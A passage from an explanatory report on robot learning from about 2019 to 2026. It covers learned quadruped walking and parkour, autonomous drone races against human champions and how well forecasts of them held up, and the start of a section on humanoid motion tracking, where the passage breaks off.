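The real-world tests were small, with five trials for each indoor task. The A1 crossed foam and a mattress every time and stepped down 15 cm in 80% of trials. The manufacturer's model-based controller failed on the uneven foam. Outdoors, the learned system never failed on sand, in mud or in tall vegetation. It succeeded in 80% of trials across a pile of cement and a pile of pebbles, and in 70% going down the stairs of a hiking trail. It had never encountered stairs in training, but a 30% failure rate is still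 too high for a robot working alone. Kumar and colleagues concluded that a truly reliable walking robot would need vision.

### Thousands of robots at once

In 2021, training a good walking policy still took between half a day and five days. This was a serious obstacle because researchers have to adjust the reward and retrain many times. Rudin and colleagues removed it by cutting training time to 20 minutes, and to less than four minutes for flat ground.

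The speed came partly from running both the simulation and the learning on one graphics card, and partly from using more robots and collecting fewer decisions from each. Before each update of the policy, the simulated robots gather a batch of decisions. Earlier simulators ran on ordinary processors and handled about 128 robots, so each robot had to walk for a long time to fill a batch. With 4,096 robots, 24 decisions each filled a batch of 98,304, and the training run made 1,500 such updates.

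The number of robots couldn't be increased indefinitely, because learning broke down when each robot contributed much less than half a second of movement per batch. The algorithm needs data on some of a command's consequences to evaluate that command. The best compromise was between 2,048 and 4,096 robots.

Rudin and colleagues also simplified the terrain curriculum into levels like those of a video game. Each robot starts in the middle of an 8-metre square. If it walks off the edge, it moves up a level, to higher steps or steeper slopes. If it covers less than half the distance it should have, it moves down. Robots that finish the top level go back to a random one, so the policy keeps practising on easier ground. The curriculum needs no separate calculation of which terrains are suitable, and the robots' positions show at a glance how far training has progressed.

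In simulation, the policy climbed 20 cm stairs almost every time. The real ANYmal also went up and down stairs, but the team limited it to 0.6 metres per second because its laser scanner produced an imperfect map of the ground and the policy was less robust at higher speeds. Their stated aim was record training time rather than the best possible walking, and the most robust policies still came from other work.

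### Adding sight

Cameras and laser scanners let a robot raise its foot before it reaches a step, but their readings are often wrong outdoors. Tall grass looks like a solid block, a shiny floor can look like a trench, and snow may hide the ground or produce no reading at all. A controller that relies on a map built from these readings will then step where nothing supports the foot, which is why the most robust walking robots had worked without cameras or scanners.

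Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, trained a policy to determine how much to rely on the map. They kept the teacher and student, but the student also received ground heights, which they deliberately corrupted in simulation. In 60% of training runs the errors were ordinary. In 30% the heights were badly shifted, as happens when the robot loses track of its position or the ground is soft. In 10% they were so noisy that they carried no information.

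Inside the student network, a gate controls how much of the map gets through:

$$b = g(b') + \alpha \odot l^e$$

$b'$ is a preliminary estimate of the situation, based on proprioception, the map and memory. $l^e$ contains the features of the map, and $\alpha$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply those features one by one. When $\alpha$ is near 0, the map features have little effect and the robot relies on proprioception, much as Lee's did. The network learns $\alpha$ from data, so nobody has to write rules for snow or grass.

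Inaccuracies in the simulation could still cause problems. In an early version, the fronts of the simulated stairs weren't quite vertical. The policy learned to exploit the slight slope, which real stairs don't have, so the team rebuilt the stairs out of boxes.

To measure the benefit of sight, the researchers compared the new controller with Lee's blind one in ten attempts at each of several step heights. The blind controller's success rate began to drop at 20 cm, where its front legs often got stuck. The new one reliably climbed steps up to 30.5 cm, and when it failed within that range, it mostly sidestepped the obstacle rather than falling. On flat ground it walked at 1.2 metres per second, twice as fast as the blind controller. On an obstacle course, the blind robot repeatedly got stuck and people had to lift and push it, while the new one finished without help.

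With its sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first stair, lifted its feet higher and climbed. It landed hard on the way down but kept its balance.

The hike was on the Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland, on a route with 120 metres of ascent and slopes of up to 38%. The robot reached the top in 31 minutes, while the signposted time for walkers is 35. It finished the loop in 78 minutes, compared with 76 in a hiking planner. It didn't fall, though people reattached a loose shoe and changed the batteries. The controller follows a commanded speed and direction, so the hike tested footwork and stamina, not route-finding.

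The final of the Subterranean Challenge was a stronger test of reliability. Four ANYmals with this controller covered more than 1,700 metres of tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces without a fall, and their team won. Miki and colleagues also reported the controller's limits. The robot might step off a narrow ledge, because its map was blank behind the edge and the controller treated the blank area as continuous ground. The robot also couldn't free a leg from a hole or climb onto a high platform.

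### What had anyone forecast?

The surveys of AI researchers did not cover quadrupeds, so there is no forecast date to compare with 2019, 2020 or 2022. The closest prediction already described is Rodney Brooks's date of 2026 or later for a laboratory robot that can get around almost any home. Climbing stairs is one part of that milestone, and ANYmal could do it forwards, sideways and diagonally by 2022, about four years before his date. But the robot would also have to find its way through an unfamiliar home, which is a different problem, so ANYmal's stair climbing does not show that his forecast was wrong.

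People did express surprise after the event. The most explicit example is Interconnects' *Pretraining quadrupeds*, a newsletter article that reviews this research up to November 2022. Its author had not expected reinforcement learning to take over a practical application in robotics "so soon". The article also quotes Joonho Lee, who worked on the papers of 2019, 2020 and 2022, as saying that he was not a big fan of reinforcement learning, but that "the robustness we can gain from such a model-free method was incredible".

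Both remarks are probably sincere, and Lee's carries some weight because he knew the older methods well. But both are about reinforcement learning, not walking itself. BigDog, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, was crossing rough terrain in 2008. Someone who predicted in 2018 that robots would soon walk through forests using model-based control would have been roughly right about the ability but surprised by the method.

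The papers themselves are even weaker evidence. Hwangbo and colleagues wrote that some of their tasks were "difficult or impossible" with earlier methods. Neither that claim nor the remark by Lee and colleagues about the supposed limits of simulators includes a year, and authors have an obvious reason to stress how hard their problem was. One can infer at most that some specialists doubted the approach. Rudin and colleagues come a little closer to recording an expectation when they say they want to change researchers' view of how long training must take. The earlier training times they list, between 12 and 120 hours, show what was normal, though not what anyone expected for 2021.

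Some roboticists were less impressed, according to Interconnects, which suggests that better hardware may explain part of the progress, since the Zurich group that trained ANYmal also helped develop the robot. Ha and colleagues also give hardware much of the credit, especially strong motors with little gearing and the cheap robots that use them. But hardware can't explain the main comparisons, because Hwangbo, Lee and Kumar each tested a learned policy against a model-based controller on the same robot, and the learned policy performed better. Hardware probably does help explain why so many laboratories could join in after 2020.

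Progress was certainly fast. Between the controllers of 2020 and 2022, the step height ANYmal could reliably climb rose by about half, and its walking speed doubled. But these sources contain no forecast of slower progress, so they don't show that quadruped capabilities arrived any earlier than forecast, though learned walking in particular may well have arrived several years early.

If after-the-fact surprise counts as evidence, optimism should too. The same *Interconnects* article includes a forecast that 2023 and 2024 would make quadrupedal navigation "seem like a solved problem". The forecast is too vague to score, but it shows how quickly an observer who had just been surprised could come to expect a great deal.

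### From 2022 to 2026

Researchers soon removed some of the limits that Miki and colleagues had listed. In *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), a newer ANYmal's agile skills included climbing onto a platform 0.9 metres high, about three times the reliable limit of early 2022. Training also became simpler. *CTS* (2024) describes a method that trains teacher and student at the same time instead of one after the other. Its blind policies took quadrupeds of several sizes over stairs and moving platforms, and the method also worked on two-legged robots.

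Simulation is no longer the only practical route. *Interconnects* describes a robot that learned to walk in the real world in 20 minutes in 2022, using a carefully restricted set of movements. Tan (2023), first author of the Minitaur simulation paper, points out in the lecture *Reinforcement Learning on Legged Robots* that some physical effects are hard to model and that no simulator can capture the full variety of the real world. Quadrupeds suit training in simulation partly because their physics is relatively easy to simulate, which may be less true of hands.

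By 2026 learned walking on four legs was an established technique, and research had moved on to speed and variety. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) reports a single policy that uses only the robot's onboard sensors and computer to handle stairs, hurdles, gaps, fallen branches and stepping stones, and switches between skills by itself. Stepping stones were among the places where Miki's robot might have stepped into empty space. The new robot's speed peaked at 6 metres per second for an instant while it was dropping from a height, which isn't comparable with the 1.5 metres per second that ANYmal sustained while running in 2019.

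## Drones that race human champions, 2016 to 2026

Drone racing allows a more direct comparison between a robot and a person than a mountain hike does. In first-person-view racing, professional pilots steer small quadcopters (drones with four propellers) through a series of gates, often at more than 100 km/h, and the first to finish wins. They fly by remote control, wearing goggles that show live video from a camera on the drone.

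An autonomous racing drone has to do the same with only its own sensors and computer. It has to work out its position, speed and tilt from camera images and motion sensors, without the physical contact that let ANYmal learn about the ground by stepping on it. Both sources get worse at high speed, because the images blur and the frame's vibration disturbs the motion sensors.

### From half walking pace to AlphaPilot

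Eleven teams entered the first autonomous drone race, at the 2016 IROS robotics conference in Daejeon, South Korea. A team from the Korean university KAIST won, according to Lockheed Martin's *AlphaPilot AI Drone Innovation Challenge*. The top speed was 0.6 metres per second, about half walking pace. For comparison, the survey *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023) reports that a human finished the whole 26-gate course in 1 minute 31 seconds. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) gives the top speeds at the next three annual races as 0.7, 2.0 and 2.5 metres per second.

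Drones could already fly faster than this when engineers prepared the route. In October 2017, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory raced its drones against Ken Loo, a professional pilot, in a warehouse. JPL's *Drone Race* (2017) gives average laps of 13.9 seconds for the drones and 11.1 for Loo. But the engineers had first carried or flown a drone around the course to map it, then computed a route on other machines and checked that it was safe. Popular Science's *Humans still rule drone racing, but NASA's AI pilot might change that* suggests that the drones might have won with more computing time that day.

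In 2019 the aerospace company Lockheed Martin and the professional Drone Racing League organized a larger contest called AlphaPilot. More than 400 teams applied and nine took part. The nine teams wrote software for identical drones, which had to fly without GPS or human guidance (Pressman, 2019, *A.I. Piloted Drones Are Going Pro, But Can't Beat the Humans Yet*). MAVLab, the drone laboratory of Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), won the final and a million dollars that December, completing the course in 12 seconds. A team from the University of Zurich came second.

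MAVLab's drone then raced Gabriel Kocher, a professional pilot, for another $250,000. It improved its time to 11 seconds, but Kocher finished in six (Pressman, 2019, *First Ever Pro Drone Race Gave an A.I.-Piloted Aircraft the $1 Million*). Press reports mentioned speeds of 90 miles per hour (145 km/h), but Bahnam and colleagues of MAVLab give their drone's peak speed as 9.2 metres per second (about 33 km/h).

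JPL's drones had taken 25% longer than their human opponent, and MAVLab's took 83% longer. The wider gap probably reflects differences in the courses, the pilots and the amount of preparation, rather than autonomous drones getting worse in those two years. These differences make it hard to see a trend in the races, which also makes it harder to judge the forecasts people made at the time.

By 2021, the Zurich group's drones could beat professional pilots with some outside help. Discover's *Meet the AI Controlled Drone That Flies Faster Than Human Pilots* (2022) describes an algorithm that took about an hour to calculate the fastest possible path around a course. A drone using that path beat the times of two professionals. Systems of this period also relied on motion capture, in which cameras around the room track the drone and provide its almost exact position. *Champion-level drone racing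 using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) calls such comparisons unfair because a human pilot sees only the view from the drone's camera.

### How Swift finds its position

Kaufmann and colleagues, mostly from the Zurich group, built Swift, a drone that races without motion capture. Its software estimates where the drone is, and a learned policy then controls its flight.

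The position estimate begins with visual-inertial odometry. A camera tracks how features of the room move across the image, an inertial measurement unit measures acceleration and rotation, and the software uses both to add up the drone's small movements 100 times a second. Small errors add up too, so the estimated position drifts from the true one, and motion blur makes the drift worse.

Swift corrects the drift by using the gates as landmarks. A neural network finds the corners of the gates in the camera image. The software has a map of the track, so it can calculate where the camera must be for the gates to appear as they do. A Kalman filter, a standard method of combining uncertain measurements, then updates the estimated drift. In simplified form,

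$$\hat{d}_{\text{new}} = \hat{d} + K(z - \hat{d}), \qquad \hat{p} = p_{\text{odo}} - \hat{d}_{\text{new}}$$

Here $\hat{d}$ is the current estimate of the drift, $z$ is the drift implied by the latest sighting of a gate, $p_{\text{odo}}$ is the position from odometry, and $\hat{p}$ is the corrected position. $K$ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the sighting is more trustworthy.

Suppose odometry puts the drone 10 metres past the start and the filter's drift estimate is 0.1 metres. A gate sighting puts the drone at 9.7 metres, which implies a drift of 0.3 metres. If $K$ is 0.5, the new drift estimate is 0.2 metres and the corrected position is 9.8 metres. The real filter does this in three dimensions and estimates how quickly the drift is growing.

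### The policy and its reward

Swift's policy receives 31 numbers. Fifteen describe the drone's position, velocity and orientation, twelve give the positions of the next gate's four corners relative to the drone, and four repeat the previous command. The policy outputs the total thrust and the desired rates of rotation about three axes, the same four quantities a human pilot controls. An ordinary flight controller converts them into commands for the four motors.

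The policy never receives images, so the training simulator doesn't have to render a realistic room, as de Croon (2023) points out in *Drone-racing champions outpaced by AI*, a commentary published alongside the Swift paper. If the position estimates are good, leaving out images removes much of the difference between simulation and reality.

The reward at each time step is

$$r_t = \lambda_1(d_{t-1} - d_t) + \lambda_2 e^{\lambda_3 \delta^4} + r^{\text{cmd}}_t - r^{\text{crash}}_t$$

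where $d_t$ is the distance to the centre of the next gate, so the first term is the progress made since the last step. In the second term, $\delta$ is the angle between the camera's line of sight and the centre of the gate, and $\lambda_3$ is negative. This term rewards keeping the gate in view, which improves the position estimate. Because of the fourth power, small angles cost almost nothing and large ones cost a lot. The third term discourages fast rotations and abrupt changes of command. Hitting a gate or leaving the permitted area costs 5 points and ends the run.

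Each simulated run lasts at most 1,500 steps, so a faster drone makes more progress and collects more reward, even though the reward does not include lap time.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning with 100 simulated drones at once. Training took 50 minutes on one workstation and covered 100 million decisions.

### Adding real errors to the simulator

Kaufmann and colleagues measured how their simulator differed from reality on the track where Swift would race, and added those differences to the simulator. They did not randomize the drone's physics, whereas researchers who trained walking robots mostly dealt with simulator errors through domain randomization.

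A policy from the first round of training flew the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in all, using position data from motion capture. The onboard system also estimated the drone's position during these flights, but the policy didn't use those estimates. Comparing them with the motion capture data showed where on the track they were wrong, and by how much. The recordings also showed where the real drone accelerated differently from the simulated one.

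The sensing errors were partly random and varied from run to run. The team modelled them with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that can generate many different error curves, all smooth and all plausible given the data. The simulator could then give the policy a new set of realistic errors each time. The flight errors were more repeatable, so a simpler method was enough:

$$a_{\text{res}} = \text{KNN}(s, c)$$

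For a given state $s$ and thrust command $c$, this method finds the five most similar moments in the recordings and uses them to predict the acceleration missing from the simulator. Hwangbo and colleagues similarly trained an actuator network for ANYmal on real data to correct one part of a simulator. Finally, Swift's policy trained for another 20 million decisions in the corrected simulator.

In simulated tests, the team compared Swift with a policy that had no such correction, a policy trained with domain randomization, and a drone that followed a precomputed fastest path. With perfect sensing and simple physics, all four finished the course, and the precomputed path gave the fastest lap. With realistic sensing errors or realistic aerodynamics, none of the alternatives could finish a lap. Kaufmann and colleagues concede that this comparison is not entirely fair, because only Swift had used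 real flight data. The alternatives all did better when given the same model of sensing errors, but only Swift finished reliably.

### Fifteen wins in 25 races

The races took place between 5 and 13 June 2022 in a hangar at Dübendorf airport, near Zurich. A professional pilot designed the track, which had seven square gates and a lap of 75 metres. Each race was three laps long. The hardest part of the track was the split-S, in which the drone flies through an upper gate, rolls over and dives back through a gate below.

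Swift's opponents were Alex Vanover, the Drone Racing League's 2019 world champion; Thomas Bitmatta, who had twice won another international title; and Marvin Schaepper, a three-time Swiss champion. They practised on the track for a week and flew drones with the same weight, shape and motors as Swift's.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
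| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

This result alone doesn't show that Swift was better than the champions. If each race had been a coin toss, Swift would still have won 15 or more about one time in five. Its times are stronger evidence, since it recorded the fastest race of the event, half a second ahead of Vanover's best. The University of Zurich's press release *Challenge Accepted* describes this as the lead over one lap, but in the paper it applies to the whole three-lap race. The difference over a single lap was 0.16 seconds.

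Swift lost ten races, four by colliding with the opponent, four by hitting a gate, and only two by being slower. It ignored its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time, while a human with a comfortable lead could slow down and avoid risks.

Swift took off 0.12 seconds sooner than the human pilots on average and made tighter turns, though the pilots were faster on some parts of the track. It also had the physical advantages of reacting to sensor readings in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and of measuring its own acceleration, which a pilot standing on the ground can't feel. The pilots' cameras, however, delivered four times as many images per second.

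Human pilots coped much better with the unexpected. A pilot can hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still flies, but Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash. It also needed the room to look as it had in training, and according to the University of Zurich it failed when there was too much light. The error models fitted only that track, that drone and those sensors, so a new course would have required new measurements.

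De Croon, a professor at TU Delft, had similar reservations. He wrote that to beat people in any racing environment, a drone would also have to cope with wind, changing light, less clearly defined gates and other racing drones (quoted by NPR's Brumfiel, 2023). He belonged to MAVLab, Zurich's rival in 2019, so he knew the problem well but wasn't a neutral observer. MAVLab soon had the chance to tackle some of these difficulties itself.

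### One camera in Abu Dhabi

In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League held a competition that removed much of the help Swift had received. The organizers supplied the drones, each with one forward-facing camera and an inertial measurement unit. They banned motion capture at every stage, including preparation, and teams couldn't measure the track precisely. The course had 11 gates in an indoor hall about 100 metres long. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), by another team, gives the course length as 170 metres. Each race was two laps.

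Without motion capture, MAVLab couldn't measure its simulator's errors as the Zurich team had done, so it returned to domain randomization. In training, Bahnam and colleagues varied almost every property of the simulated drone, mostly by 40% to 50%. Some of the forces they later measured in their fastest flight differed from the expected values by more than 30%, but the drone remained stable.

Their policy sent commands directly to the four motors, 500 times a second, whereas Swift's went through a conventional flight controller. Such controllers behave unpredictably when the motors are close to their limits, as they are for much of a race. The network was small enough to run on the drone's flight-control chip.

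To find its position, the drone detected gate corners and combined them with motion measurements, much as Swift did. The team had to solve several problems on site. Crashes and repairs kept shifting the camera's angle, so after each one the team flew a lap with a cautious policy. A program then adjusted the assumed angle until the gates in the recorded images lined up with their positions on the map. Sharp turns pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times the force of gravity, and its false readings caused several crashes. The team changed the software to ignore the accelerometer during those turns and rely on a model of the drone's physics instead. A faulty cable spoiled many images, but the drone once completed both laps with half its images corrupted.

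The Delft team MAVLab won the time trial for autonomous drones and then faced three human world champions in single-race knockout rounds. Its drone won the quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and the semi-final in 16.59, and neither opponent finished. In the final, neither drone finished, and MAVLab took the title. The best human time in the later rounds was 19.14 seconds, so MAVLab's drone was clearly faster. However, it finished only two of its three knockout races, and three races are too few to show much about its reliability.

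The victory was also limited to one AI team. Two others, including KAIST, failed to finish their quarter-finals and lost to human pilots.

MAVLab overcame some of the difficulties on de Croon's list but not others. Its drone could race in a hall without motion capture and tolerate bad images. But there was no wind, and the software depended on gates being rectangular. The drone also couldn't detect other drones. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, it caught up with a slower one, flew into it and finished third.

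### A human wins in 2026

The second Abu Dhabi championship took place on 21 and 22 January 2026, and this time the human-versus-machine final was best of nine. Minchan Kim, a South Korean world champion, faced a drone from TII Racing, the team of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. TII had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event, 12.032 seconds, ahead of MAVLab's 12.832.

With the score at 4–4, the drone hit a gate in the ninth race and couldn't recover, so Kim won. Accounts differ on who was ahead at the time. *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*, the organizers' press release on Business Wire, says Kim was leading, while Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, describes him following the drone closely enough to worry about its turbulence.

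According to Dajani, Kim often let the drone take an early lead and flew cleanly behind it until it crashed. That strategy works against a fast opponent that can't recover from mistakes. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the TII team, said recovery was the main difference between the human and the drone. She also said that unfamiliar lighting could disturb the drone's camera and that another drone nearby could make it lose control. Kaufmann and colleagues had reported the same recovery and lighting problems in their 2023 paper on Swift.

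Kim beat a different team from the one that had won in 2025, so his win doesn't mean that autonomous racing got worse. The longer format also gave the drone more chances to crash, and Kim won by only one race, 5–4.

Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, reports that a Czech team reached the top ten in a later 2026 autonomous drone racing contest in the United States. All the teams flew the same drone, with a single camera and no GPS. No human pilots took part, so the contest didn't provide another comparison with people.

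### Who predicted 2023?

In October 2019, just before the first AlphaPilot race, the technology site CNET published *Meet the robot racing drone that could beat human pilots by 2023*. The 2023 date very probably came from Ryan Gury, the Drone Racing League's chief technology officer. Later that month, Tech Brew's *Drone Racing League Launches AI Competition* reported his projection that autonomous drones would beat the world's best human pilots in 2023.

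Adams reports in *AI-powered Drone Beaten by Human Pilot in Landmark Race* that, after Kocher's easy win in December, the league still predicted AI drones would "reign supreme" by 2023. That is a much stronger claim than CNET's "could beat".

Other people expected machines to win eventually but gave no year, so their predictions can't be judged early or late. JPL wrote in 2017 that AI "could soon match" professional pilots, and Air & Space's *Human Beats AI in a Drone Race, But Just Barely* advised readers to bet on the machine "in the long term". Gury said only "one day" in Front Office Sports' *Humans vs. AI*. Kocher also thought machines would probably overtake human pilots soon.

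In 2019, the New York Times' *A.I. Is Flying Drones (Very, Very Slowly)* said that it would be an accomplishment for an autonomous drone to complete a racecourse faster than 5.6 miles per hour (2.5 metres per second). JPL's drones had already flown faster than that in 2017, and MAVLab's drone averaged 6.8 metres per second in December 2019. However, the article was describing the present and did not predict how long progress would take.

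That leaves 2023 as the only dated forecast. Whether it was right depends on what counts as beating the best pilots:

| Test | First met | Compared with 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat professionals' times with help from motion capture | By July 2021 | At least 1.5 years early |
| Win most races against champions, using onboard sensors | June 2022 | 0.5 to 1.5 years early |
| Publish such a result | August 2023 | On time |
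| Beat champions at an independent competition | April 2025 | About 1.3 years late |
| Beat champions consistently | Not by January 2026 | At least 2 years late |

The June 2022 races fit Gury's wording best, because Swift's opponents were among the world's best pilots and his forecast did not require a public event or a win every time. Judged by those races, drones arrived slightly earlier than he predicted. His date would have seemed exactly right to anyone following the news, because the team did not announce the races until the paper came out in August 2023, according to University of Zurich's *On the cover page of Nature*.

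The April 2025 date is a reasonable alternative for readers who think a race on the researchers' own track, after motion-capture measurements, shouldn't count. DeGeurin (2026) draws this distinction in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, but misdates the Abu Dhabi race to November 2025. Gury was somewhat too optimistic by that test, and the league's "reign supreme" was too optimistic by any reasonable test.

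The capability therefore arrived roughly on schedule. The case offers little evidence that forecasters either underestimated or overestimated drones, because there was only one dated forecast and it had no probability attached. Gury also had a commercial interest in an exciting date, since his league was promoting a new series of AI races.

His forecast was still bold, because at the time the league's chief executive, Nicholas Horbaczewski, was saying that no autonomous drone could match a human pilot. But 2023 was a plausible guess given the speeds on record. Top speeds at the annual IROS races had grown by about 60% a year. At that rate, drones would have reached Swift's peak of about 22 metres per second in 2024 if they started from the 2.5 metres per second of the 2019 race, or in late 2021 if they started from the 9.2 metres per second of the AlphaPilot final. The tracks differed too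 much for either calculation to be reliable.

The University of Zurich's press release nevertheless describes Swift's victory as something that "seemed unattainable just a few years ago". That may have been true for many people, but the technology chief of a leading drone league had publicly predicted it less than three years before the races. If his "in 2023" means the middle of that year, he was off by about a year at most. Christophe De Wagter, who led the Delft team, showed milder surprise in 2025. In Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship*, he says he had always wondered when AI would compete with human pilots in real competitions and was proud to have made it happen "already this year", but he doesn't say which year he had expected.

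## Parkour, flips and dance, 2020 to 2026

Parkour, the sport of crossing obstacles by running, jumping, climbing and vaulting, requires many different movements in quick succession, whereas drone racing repeats a few kinds of turn. Robots performed a form of parkour before any robot had learned it by trial and error, so the earliest acrobatic videos are evidence about model-based control.

### Atlas's choreographed routines

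Atlas, a two-legged research robot made by Boston Dynamics, did a backflip in a video from late 2017, more than a year before ANYmal's first learned controller was published. Parkour videos followed in 2018, 2019 and 2021.

For Atlas's 2019 routine, engineers described each manoeuvre in general terms, and an optimization program turned the description into a motion the robot could physically perform. According to Boston Dynamics' *Atlas* (2019), a model-predictive controller then tracked these motions and blended one into the next. This kind of controller constantly predicts the robot's movement over the next moments and picks the forces with the best predicted result. The routine worked about 80% of the time. Boston Dynamics says Atlas usually falls over when the controller's model of the robot is inaccurate.

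Atlas corrected its balance during its dance and floor routines but did not use any information about its surroundings. Boston Dynamics' *Flipping the Script with Atlas* explains that in the 2021 parkour routine, a depth camera measured distances 15 times a second, and software picked out the flat faces of boxes and ramps. Engineers supplied a rough map of the course, marked with the stunts to perform. Atlas then chose the best-fitting movements from a library prepared in advance, and the controller adjusted their force, posture and timing.

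Atlas could improvise a little. If someone moved a box half a metre to the side, Atlas would find it and jump there, but if the box was too far away, the robot would stop. The controller could adapt a jump off a 40 cm platform to a 52 cm one, but it couldn't go from a fast jog into a backflip. Benjamin Stephens, who led the work on Atlas's controls, called the parkour "kind of a choreographed routine" in a video quoted by Futurism.

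The videos also show the successful takes. Boston Dynamics' *Leaps, Bounds, and Backflips* reports that the routine lasted almost 90 seconds and that the vault over a beam worked only about half the time during filming. If a routine has ten moves that each work 95% of the time, the full sequence works about 60% of the time, and adding a vault that works half the time cuts this to about 30%.

### Quadrupeds that learned to climb

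Ordinary trial and error works poorly on high obstacles. A simulated robot rewarded for moving forward soon learns to walk up to a wall, but nearly every attempt to climb it then fails, so the robot gets no signal that climbing could earn more reward.

Zhuang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Parkour Learning*, solved this by first letting the simulated robot pass through the obstacles, at a price:

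$$r_{\text{penetrate}} = -v_x \sum_p \left(\alpha_5\,\mathbf{1}[p] + \alpha_6\,d(p)\right)$$

The sum runs over points $p$ on the robot's body. $\mathbf{1}[p]$ is 1 if the point is inside an obstacle and 0 otherwise, $d(p)$ is its distance from the obstacle's surface, $\alpha_5$ and $\alpha_6$ are fixed weights, and $v_x$ is the forward speed. The factor $v_x$ keeps the robot from reducing its total penalty by sprinting through the obstacle. Doubling its speed halves the time it spends inside but doubles the penalty at each moment, so the total stays the same. The robot can reduce the total by lifting more of its body over the obstacle. The training program raises the obstacles as the robot improves, and in a second stage it makes them solid.

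In simulation, policies trained this way climbed successfully in 95% of trials and leapt across gaps in 82%. Policies trained on solid obstacles from the start never succeeded at either.

Zhuang and colleagues trained five skills separately: climbing, leaping, crawling, squeezing through slits and running. They then trained one policy to imitate all five, using the teacher-student method used earlier on ANYmal. This policy received depth images instead of exact measurements of the obstacle. It needed a memory because, when the robot's front feet are on top of a box, its rear legs still have to clear an edge that appeared in earlier images. In simulation, a version without memory never climbed successfully.

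The real robot was Unitree's A1, whose thigh joints are 26 cm above the ground when it stands. In ten trials of each task, it climbed a 40 cm obstacle eight times, leapt a 60 cm gap eight times and crawled under a 20 cm barrier nine times. After a failed climb it sometimes backed away and took another run-up, which nobody had programmed it to do.

*ANYmal Parkour*, published a few months earlier, used a separate policy for each of its five skills: walking, jumping, climbing up, climbing down and crouching. A navigation policy chose a skill and gave it a target position, a heading and a time limit. It learned what each skill could do, including things the designers hadn't planned. In narrow spaces, for example, it used the jumping skill to turn the robot on the spot. It sent the robot straight down from boxes up to about a metre high, but beyond that it chose a longer, safer route more often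 as the boxes got higher.

In 1,000 simulated runs on each of three difficult courses, the system reached the target 96% to 98% of the time. With skills and targets chosen by hand, the success rates were 95%, 61% and 75%. The real ANYmal crossed obstacles at up to 2 metres per second, and once got up and finished the course after falling off a box, but the 0.9-metre climb took place in simulation. The system contained eight neural networks, some of which had to be retrained whenever another changed.

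Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots*, used a single network that also chose the robot's direction. On tilted ramps, the robot has to take off at a particular angle and turn immediately, and it failed when a trained person steered it with a joystick. The team also penalized footsteps within 5 cm of an edge, because the policy otherwise saved energy by stepping dangerously close to it. Their A1 robot got onto a 50 cm box and across an 80 cm gap, but the success rates are rough because each setting had only five trials.

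All of this still took a lot of human work. *Parkour in the Wild* (2025) extended the five ANYmal skills to nine, each with its own training schedule and separately tuned rewards. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* reduced this work by returning to optimization. In eight minutes, a program that treated the robot as a single rigid body produced 180,000 short movements, totaling 15.5 hours. A network learned to trot and bound from these movements, and reinforcement learning then adapted both gaits to obstacles.

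The resulting robot, HOUND, covered 1.1 km of a university campus and 340 metres of forest. It trotted down stairs when told to go slowly and bounded when told to go fast. It briefly reached 4.25 metres per second while crossing a 60 cm step, whereas robots using most earlier obstacle controllers had moved at about 1 metre per second. The optimized movements in HOUND's training served much the same purpose as the templates in Atlas's library, but the policy could alter and combine them much more freely.

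### How a humanoid copies a person

A quadruped can learn to climb from a reward for moving forward, but a humanoid has more joints and many more ways to fall. Engineers would also struggle to write a reward for a cartwheel. Most acrobatic humanoids therefore learn by motion tracking, in which the policy imitates a recorded human movement. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) shows the whole process on the Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall.

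They started with ordinary video of a person, and software reconstructed the movement in three dimensions. Such reconstructions contain errors, so the team first had a simulated human figure try each movement and kept only those it could complete.

The next step, called retargeting, fitted the movement to the robot's body. A program changed the proportions of the human model until 12 of its body parts lined up with the robot's in a resting pose. It then adjusted the model's poses to bring those parts as close as possible to the robot's throughout the movement. This produced the robot's joint angles at every moment.

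The robot can't simply play this list back, because it has different weight and strength from the person and would probably fall. Instead, a policy learns in simulation to stay close to the recording without falling. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, use a particularly simple reward for this:

$$r_{\text{task}} = \sum_{\chi} \exp\left(-\frac{\bar{e}_\chi}{\sigma_\chi^2}\right)$$

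The sum covers position, orientation, speed and rate of rotation. For each of these, $\bar{e}_\chi$ is the squared error averaged over selected body parts, and $\sigma_\chi$ sets how much error is tolerable. If $\sigma$ for position were 30 cm, a robot whose body parts were all 10 cm out of place would earn 0.89 of a possible 1, and at 60 cm it would earn 0.02. Small penalties discourage jerky commands, joints near their limits and collisions between the robot's own limbs. If the robot has drifted sideways, the program shifts the recording with it, so the robot doesn't have to distort the movement to get back into place.

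A policy trained to jump often learns to stay on the ground because that avoids bad landings. Gao and colleagues therefore ended early attempts only when the robot was 1.5 metres away from the recorded movement, then gradually tightened the limit to 0.3 metres. They also started attempts at random points in the movement. A robot that always starts a backflip from the beginning rarely gets to practise the landing, and until it can land, it gets little reward for taking off.

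### Correcting for the real robot

On the real G1, policies trained in this way could follow the movements, but not very well. Gao and colleagues recorded the robot's attempts with motion capture and replayed the same commands in the simulator, where the movement came out differently. They then trained a second network, $\pi^\Delta$, to correct the commands so that the simulated robot would move as the real one had:
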